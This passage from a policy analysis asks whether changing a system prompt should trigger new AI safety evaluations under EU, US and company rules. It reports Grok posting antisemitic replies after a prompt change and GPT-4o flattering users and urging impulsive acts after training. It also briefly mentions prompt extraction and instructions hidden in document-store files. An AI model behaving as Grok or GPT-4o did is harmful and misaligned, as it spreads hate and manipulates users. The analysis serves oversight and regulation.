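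The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and presents the threshold as mainly a rule for the future. A company that crossed it would have to document its own changes and training data, but not the whole model. If the original model had systemic risk, the company would also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified version.

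When a retailer fine-tunes a model through another company's service, it can be unclear which of them has modified the model. The retailer supplies the examples, but the service runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission decides this case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

None of these thresholds exempts the original developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of one life cycle. For a model with systemic risk, the developer has to assess and reduce risks throughout that cycle, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. A developer that rewrites its own chatbot's system prompt therefore can't rely on the one-third rule, although the Commission doesn't specify whether a new prompt counts as a key decision.

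Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission does recognise that a model's abilities depend on more than its weights. It advises developers who argue that their model is not among the most advanced to report any information that bears on its capabilities, such as expected tool use and context length. The Commission also says that having safeguards does not exempt a model from the systemic-risk rules. A system prompt that tells the model to refuse dangerous requests is presumably such a safeguard, so adding one would not exempt the developer from those rules.

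### Did the provider foresee the change?

The second test applies to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Under Annex I, they also include some products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

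*Article 3* of the Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. *Article 43*, on the same site, requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the current user just keeps using the system.

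Under *Article 25*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

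Neither the definition nor these conditions mention weights or compute. *Recital 128*, also on the AI Act Service Desk, lists a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of relevant changes, and a company can make either without changing the model. The recital is also broader than the definition, because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties of their own.

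In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, proposes a list of changes that could affect compliance. The list includes "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities", alongside new tools, additional data sources and software that lets a model act as an agent. Fine-tuning appears in a separate group of changes to the model. The list is a suggestion for future guidelines and has no legal force, but it does fit the definition.

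The condition that a prompt must unlock new capabilities seems too narrow. CERRE itself proposes that changes in bias or robustness should count, and a prompt can cause these without adding any capability. For example, if a sentence like those Neumann and colleagues tested changed how a recruitment system ranked candidates from one ethnic group, the system's compliance would be in doubt.

### A retailer that screens job applicants

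In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video. CERRE says this is probably a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed.

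Smaller changes are harder to judge. The department might use the same system for all vacancies, retrain it every year on recent applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist on the vendor's settings page. Lowering the cut-off alters neither the code nor the training data, but it can still change who gets an interview. Adding an instruction to a system prompt is much like changing that setting, except that the effects are harder to predict.

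A prompt can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. In another of CERRE's examples, a company connects to a general-purpose chatbot and sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt. The chatbot returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company hasn't changed any weights, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 because it has given the chatbot a new purpose. It would have to carry out a conformity assessment and meet a provider's other duties. If it instead fine-tuned the same model on 17 million poems, neither test would normally apply.

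It is less clear whether a company counts as a provider when no one has designed a tool for the purpose. Suppose a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and personnel staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' qualifications but rank the candidates themselves. CERRE says it is uncertain whether this use is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider. If it is, an employee's own prompt could create legal duties for the employer. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers, which would defeat the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

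An agent with access to a company's files might start assessing employees as one step in a larger task, although nobody told it to. Article 25 is written for cases where someone has changed the system's purpose, and CERRE considers it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

Customer service is not in itself a high-risk use, so a retailer could rewrite its shopping assistant's system prompt every day without meeting the second test. The retailer would meet it by telling the assistant to score job applicants, and might meet it by telling the assistant to diagnose illnesses, since software with a medical purpose can be a medical device.

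A company that becomes a provider by writing a prompt may know very little about the model it uses. Under recent amendments to Article 25, the original provider has to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The company that wrote the prompt would still have to meet a provider's obligations without that help.

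### Planned changes and document stores

A change is a substantial modification only if it was unforeseen, so a provider can influence in advance which changes count. A provider that expects to revise its system prompt every month could describe the kinds of revision it plans, the limits it will observe and the tests it will run each time. Revisions within that plan would then not be substantial modifications. CERRE points out that this is a strategic choice for providers, since a broad first assessment takes more work but leaves fewer changes to reassess later.

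The same approach should work for retrieval. The Act's definition doesn't mention document stores, but CERRE's list includes integrating additional data sources. Connecting a recruitment system to a new collection of performance reviews would be a much bigger change than replacing last year's job descriptions with this year's. A provider could plan for the second kind of change by defining which documents belong in the store and who may edit them.

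A separate exception covers systems that keep learning after they go on sale, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. A system that saves notes from its conversations and retrieves them later arguably does this, even though its weights stay fixed. A document store that employees edit by hand probably doesn't qualify, so its provider would have to rely on the general rule about foreseen changes.

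Even a planned change to one system can make another perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and others use that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The other systems now receive scores unlike those their providers tested them with and may perform worse, although nobody has modified them. Language models that receive one another's output have the same problem, because one model's reply becomes part of another's context.

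CERRE looks to other EU rules for ways to separate minor changes from significant ones. The Commission's guide to product rules treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, and a provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't change. Under draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, the test is whether an update creates new routes of attack or makes known attacks more likely. By that standard, letting outside suppliers add files to a document store would deserve more scrutiny than correcting the wording of a prompt, because a supplier's file could contain instructions for the model.

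### Dates and missing guidance

The second test does not yet apply to anyone, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the rules for the uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

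The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

*Article 96* of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. In June 2026, CERRE described them as still in preparation. Until the Commission issues them, providers have to decide for themselves whether a new system prompt affects compliance.

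### Rules in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The 100-billion-weight model in the example above would fall below that threshold. Developers must publish a report on each new model and each "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but the law doesn't define that phrase. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Each large company therefore in effect sets its own test, and could choose whether to count changes to a system prompt.

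A July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of accuracy and ideological neutrality. Vendors can show what judgements they have built into a model by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and agencies should avoid demanding the weights where practicable. The neutrality standard makes an exception for partisan judgements that the user's prompt has requested. The order thus recognises that a prompt can determine a model's political slant, but it does not itself require new tests when a prompt is revised.

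The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule for medical devices that resembles the EU's rule on foreseen changes. When a manufacturer applies for authorisation, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes to a device cleared through the FDA's most common route need a new application if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if they make a major change to the intended use. The same rules would apply to revising a prompt inside such a device as to retraining its model.

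A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not disclose details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a new prompt or tool for a model already on the market would count as a release.

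### Triggers in company frameworks

AI companies also have their own rules about when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Earlier versions of three companies' rules tied new tests mainly to gains in capability, and none listed a changed system prompt as a trigger.

| Framework | What called for a new evaluation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, May 2025 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods |
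| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, May 2024 | As an aim, every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress |

Effective compute adjusts the amount of training compute for improvements in training methods. Better prompting presumably came under Anthropic's six-month rule, as an elicitation method. That rule would have triggered an evaluation after six months of better prompts and tools, but not after any single new prompt. Six months could be a long wait after a sudden advance. Davidson and colleagues estimated that, on many benchmarks, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting was more than twice the fourfold increase in effective compute that would have triggered an evaluation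 if it had come from training.

OpenAI's rule most readily covered changes outside the weights. Its examples included agents that substantially advance what AI can do and significant new features for an existing model, if these made the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer applicable. A new system prompt could have met this description if it gave the model access to powerful tools or removed an instruction that OpenAI had relied on as a safeguard. A prompt that only made the model more sarcastic or flattering would not have qualified, because the framework dealt with severe harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

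Companies revise these documents often, and later versions may set different triggers. The versions in the table also left much to the company's judgement. For example, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether a deployment had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and a team that sees a new prompt as routine configuration may never ask them to.

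## Is it sound to treat prompts as low-impact configuration?

Treating prompts as low-impact configuration is sound for judging whether a model has a dangerous ability, provided that evaluators have already tried hard to elicit it. The same assumption fails for judging how a model tends to behave, because its behaviour with one prompt is weak evidence of its behaviour with another. In 2025 and 2026, xAI and Anthropic each traced a product fault partly or wholly to a few lines of instructions.

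The case for exempting prompts from new evaluations runs as follows:

1. A prompt only brings out what the model already has.
2. A thorough evaluation before release has already measured that.
3. A company can easily reverse a change of prompt.
4. Therefore, a new prompt needs no new evaluation.

### Does a prompt only bring out what the model already has?

Treating prompts as low-impact configuration is mostly sound when it comes to a model's abilities. A prompt rarely gives a model a new skill, but it can supply knowledge or tell the model how to use a tool. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, compare a model that retrieves documents from an ordinary company archive with one that retrieves them from a nuclear oversight agency. The two models could have identical weights, but only the second system raises a major new risk.

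For propensities, the claim is true but doesn't show that prompts are low-impact. A chat model can already write insults and bad medical advice, and the prompt strongly affects how often it does.

If bringing out something already present in a model never required an evaluation, a lot of fine-tuning wouldn't need one either. Training on a single good answer can bring out an ability that was already in the weights, and emergent misalignment seems to make an existing character more probable instead of creating a new one.

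### What did the earlier evaluation measure?

Let s(P) be a model's score on a test of some ability when it is given the prompt P. Evaluators who try many prompts, and also fine-tune the model, are estimating the highest score that any prompt could achieve:

maximum ability = max over all P of s(P)

By definition, no new prompt can exceed this maximum. If a model can't help build a weapon even at its best, a new system prompt won't change that unless it supplies the missing knowledge or tools. But evaluators who used only a default prompt P₀ have measured only s(P₀), and a better prompt might score much higher.

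A propensity is the rate r(P) at which a behaviour appears with the prompt P. The maximum rate across all prompts is not very useful, because it is close to 100% for almost any behaviour a prompt can ask for. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives medical advice in 1% of relevant conversations under its present prompt, and in 100% when the prompt tells it to. Neither figure is enough to predict what will happen if the marketing team adds "Be as helpful as possible about our supplements."

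| Earlier evaluation | Abilities under a new prompt | Propensities under a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One default prompt | At least the measured level, possibly much higher with a better prompt | Unknown, since the test measured the rate under the old prompt |
| Strong elicitation, including fine-tuning | Probably no higher than the measured level, unless the prompt adds knowledge or tools | Unknown, though the test may show that the behaviour is possible |

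Even for abilities, measuring the maximum is enough only if that maximum is low enough to be safe. Once a model is capable of something dangerous, its developer has to rely on safeguards, and the system prompt may be one of them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists system prompts as a safeguard alongside safety training and filters. xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it may run smaller evaluations in between, for example after a serious incident or when it releases an updated model. It doesn't list a changed system prompt as a reason for a smaller evaluation, but it does list a material change in its grounds for accepting a risk, which arguably covers deleting an instruction to refuse dangerous requests.

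The maximum also doesn't measure the harm a system can do by performing badly. A system that ranks job applicants has to be accurate with the prompt it uses. If a revised prompt lowers its accuracy from 95% to 85%, the extra errors can harm applicants even though the model could still reach 95% with the old prompt.

### A length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how a prompt lowered performance in this way in April 2026. Anthropic added a 22-word instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to make a wordy new model, Claude Opus 4.7, more concise. The instruction limited text between tool uses to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail.

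Anthropic tested the change for several weeks, found no decline and released it on 16 April. While investigating user complaints, its engineers then removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

This was a small effect, and Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The instruction also can't explain most of the complaints, which began in early March. Anthropic attributes the rest to two other changes. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this after 34 days. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and it fixed this after 15 days. None of the three changed the model's weights, but to users they looked like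 a general decline in quality.

A drop of 3% is easy to miss. If it means the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a test would need about 2,900 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, but an evaluation with a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the change.

### Grok and GPT-4o

Deleting a line of text takes a minute, but the harm a bad prompt does also depends on how long it takes someone to notice:

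extra harmful replies = increase in failure rate × relevant requests per day × days until the fix

Suppose 500 of the retailer's 10,000 daily requests are about medical matters, and a new prompt raises the failure rate on these from 1% to 10%. That makes 45 extra failures a day. If the retailer notices after four days, the assistant will have given 180 more pieces of medical advice than it would have under the old prompt.

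Two incidents from 2025 allow a rough comparison between changing a model's instructions and changing its weights. The first involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. Grok began to post antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed the next morning, and xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

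xAI used ablations to trace the behaviour to three instructions totalling 55 words. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should be engaging and reply like a human. None called for hate speech. According to xAI, they led Grok to match earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. A test with only polite messages might well have missed the problem.

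The second incident began on 24 April, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

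OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of its pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy.

| | Grok | GPT-4o | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Instructions, including 55 words that xAI blamed | Weights, through new training | Instructions, including 22 words on length |
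| Release | 7 July 2025 | 24–25 April 2025 | 16 April 2026 |
| Time until the company identified a problem | Less than 13 hours | About three days | Up to four days |
| First remedy | Bot disabled after 16 hours | New system prompt on the night of 27 April | Instruction removed on 20 April |
| Full repair | Instructions removed within days | Return to the old weights, begun on 28 April and completed in about 24 hours | The same |

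The few lines in Grok's prompt had a more extreme effect than OpenAI's training run, so the work or computing that goes into a change is a poor guide to its consequences. Grok posted its replies in public, while GPT-4o flattered people in private conversations. That probably explains the difference in detection time, rather than the fact that one change was to a prompt and the other to weights.

Both companies fixed the problem quickly. OpenAI still had the old weights, so it could undo the training almost as fast as xAI could remove its instructions. But neither could undo what people had already read or acted on. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many of them.

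These are notorious cases described by the companies responsible, so they can't show whether prompts or training cause more harm in general. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, considers it likely that Grok's training and the material it draws on played a role as well as the instructions, so another model might have followed the same three instructions without praising Hitler.

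### Telling a bad prompt from bad training

OpenAI's first public explanation for GPT-4o's flattery was wrong. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes an OpenAI employee who said the model had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. Willison then compared the old and new system prompts, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", which seemed likely to cause flattery. OpenAI later said that this phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was only a temporary workaround.

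OpenAI says it changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, before it could restore the old weights. This is evidence against treating prompts as low-impact. If a prompt can suppress much of a trained fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users, a careless prompt can presumably cause a fault of similar size.

Prompts are easier to reverse than training, though, because a trained habit can survive into later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models came to mention goblins and similar creatures too often. The company linked the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality and to a reward signal in training that favoured such words. It withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. OpenAI then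 added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool, to limit the habit there.

Reversibility is therefore a good reason to require less testing for a new prompt than for a new model. But it helps only if the company monitors the product well enough to notice problems, keeps the old prompt, and can tolerate the harm done before switching back. A shop could more easily accept a day of overly chatty replies than a day of unsafe advice about blood-pressure tablets.

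### Adding a risk check to the compute threshold

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the EU's compute threshold for modified models but adding a check on every modification. A company that exceeds the threshold would still take on the duties of a model provider, and so would a company below it if a "consequence scan" found that its change created major risks.

The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank each failure by its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect. In a common version, engineers score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. If the retailer let its assistant discuss supplements, unsafe advice might score 9 × 4 × 7 = 252, while an awkward phrase in a new greeting might score 1 × 5 × 2 = 10.

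Under this proposal, a new system prompt would normally count as insubstantial. Hacker and Holweg make an exception for prompts that introduce or amplify a major risk, such as an instruction to deceive people or produce hate speech. The exception could also cover a custom chatbot that impersonates doctors or lawyers without safeguards.

The scan takes much less work than a full evaluation, but it relies on people to foresee what a prompt will do. It would catch an instruction to write hate speech but might miss one to reflect the tone of a post. Anthropic's engineers didn't foresee the effect of their length limit even after weeks of testing. The proposal's legal basis is also uncertain, because Hacker and Holweg extend the AI Act's rule on high-risk systems to general-purpose models by analogy.

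They also argue that rules for models are sometimes the wrong tool. In one example, a factory's assistant retrieves an outdated maintenance manual, and a worker is injured. Testing the model wouldn't help, because it would accurately report what the manual says. They would leave such cases to liability law, which gives the factory a reason to keep its documents current, and to the rules for high-risk systems where those apply. The same argument could apply to many bad prompts.

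### Small fine-tunes escape too

Critics also complain that the compute threshold exempts nearly all fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg imagine a company that fine-tunes a powerful model on hateful posts from the online forum 4chan. If only compute counted, the company would not become a provider, because the training would use far too little compute. The rules for high-risk systems wouldn't apply to an ordinary chatbot, and the original developer might not know about the fine-tuning, so nobody would have to assess the new model's risks.

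*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance professionals, makes the same criticism and adds that companies often can't measure the compute reliably because they lack information from the original developer. It also describes how firms apply the rules to prompts. One company sells a platform of chatbots built on GPT-4, adding only prompts and retrieval. The company concluded that it had no duties as a model provider, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway.

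Requiring an evaluation whenever the weights change would be no better, because it would cover a LoRA that teaches an assistant to write shorter greetings but not the instructions that changed Grok. Hacker and Holweg considered treating every fine-tune as substantial until tests show otherwise. They preferred the scan because many smaller companies couldn't run such tests.

### Testing the model and the prompt together

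Hacker and Holweg would also have the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks, and the company that adapts it test the result in the setting where it will be used. If the adapted version later caused harm, investigators could give the same input to the base model. If the base model behaved well, they would normally hold the adapting company responsible.

A fault can need both a prompt and particular weights, as it does in models trained with inoculation prompting. The base model would then pass its tests, and a customer could be unfairly blamed for a reasonable prompt.

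A more common complaint is that prompts change too often to test each time. CERRE warns that if the EU treated too many updates as substantial, providers might stop improving their systems to avoid new paperwork. But since the length-limit incident, Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continue its ablations, and introduce riskier changes gradually. So at least one large developer considers it practical to test every prompt change for an important product.

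Whether a smaller company can afford this depends on how rare a failure it wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2%, the retailer would need about 2,300 test messages for each version of its prompt. At 1,000 input tokens per message and OpenAI's standard rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, the input would cost about $18 per version, plus the cost of generating and grading the replies. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it would need about 235,000 messages per version, with input costing about $1,900. The retailer could run the smaller test every time it edits the prompt, but probably not the larger one.

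Some companies also build a new prompt for each conversation by inserting the customer's name, history or preferences. They can't test every prompt in advance, but they can test the template with a varied sample of customer details, including those, such as religion or ethnicity, that have changed models' answers in experiments.

Small changes can also add up. If each weekly revision raised the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, every comparison with the previous week might look fine, but after a year the rate would have risen by more than 10 points. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. The retailer would then compare its current prompt with the one it first assessed, as well as with last week's. CERRE acknowledges that such checks would raise compliance costs.

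### Publishing prompts with a record of changes

Publishing system prompts takes almost no effort and lets outsiders see when an instruction changes. After the Grok incident, xAI said it would publish the new system prompt on GitHub. Willison had to use leaked prompts to compare the two versions for GPT-4o, and wished OpenAI would publish its prompts as Anthropic does. People often manage to extract secret prompts, which weakens any objection that publishing a prompt lets competitors copy it and attackers look for its weaknesses.

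The bigger problem is that readers can't reliably predict a prompt's effects. Willison's comparison drew attention to a phrase that turned out not to be the cause. Grok's published instructions were also an incomplete guide. Czopek reports that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a public instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed the posts a few days later on old instructions that its code update had brought back, although the new instruction had seemed the obvious explanation. A useful record would therefore have to include the model version and everything the software adds to the context. Outsiders could then rerun the old and new versions and measure the difference, as long as the company still offered access to both.

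### Triggers based on measured behaviour

A company could also run a fixed set of tests before and after every update, and carry out a full evaluation if any result moved by more than an agreed margin. The same rule would apply to prompts, fine-tunes, document stores and software settings. CERRE proposes something similar for high-risk systems, with numerical thresholds where possible.

The company would have to test every change to find out whether it needed more testing. It would also catch only the changes in behaviour it had thought to measure. OpenAI could have set strict margins on all its existing tests in April 2025 and still released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because none of those tests measured sycophancy. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said it will treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release.

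False alarms are another drawback. If a company tracks 50 independent measures and investigates any change that would occur by chance 5% of the time, a harmless update has a 92% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Investigating only changes that would occur by chance 0.1% of the time reduces this to about 5%, but the company then needs many more test examples to detect a real problem.

CERRE suggests listing which changes count as substantial and which don't, modelled on EU guidance for medical software, which gives examples of both kinds and a flowchart. Such lists would spare companies from testing every corrected spelling mistake. For prompts, the exempt list would have to be short, because it could easily have included instructions to keep replies brief or match a user's tone, which can have substantial effects.
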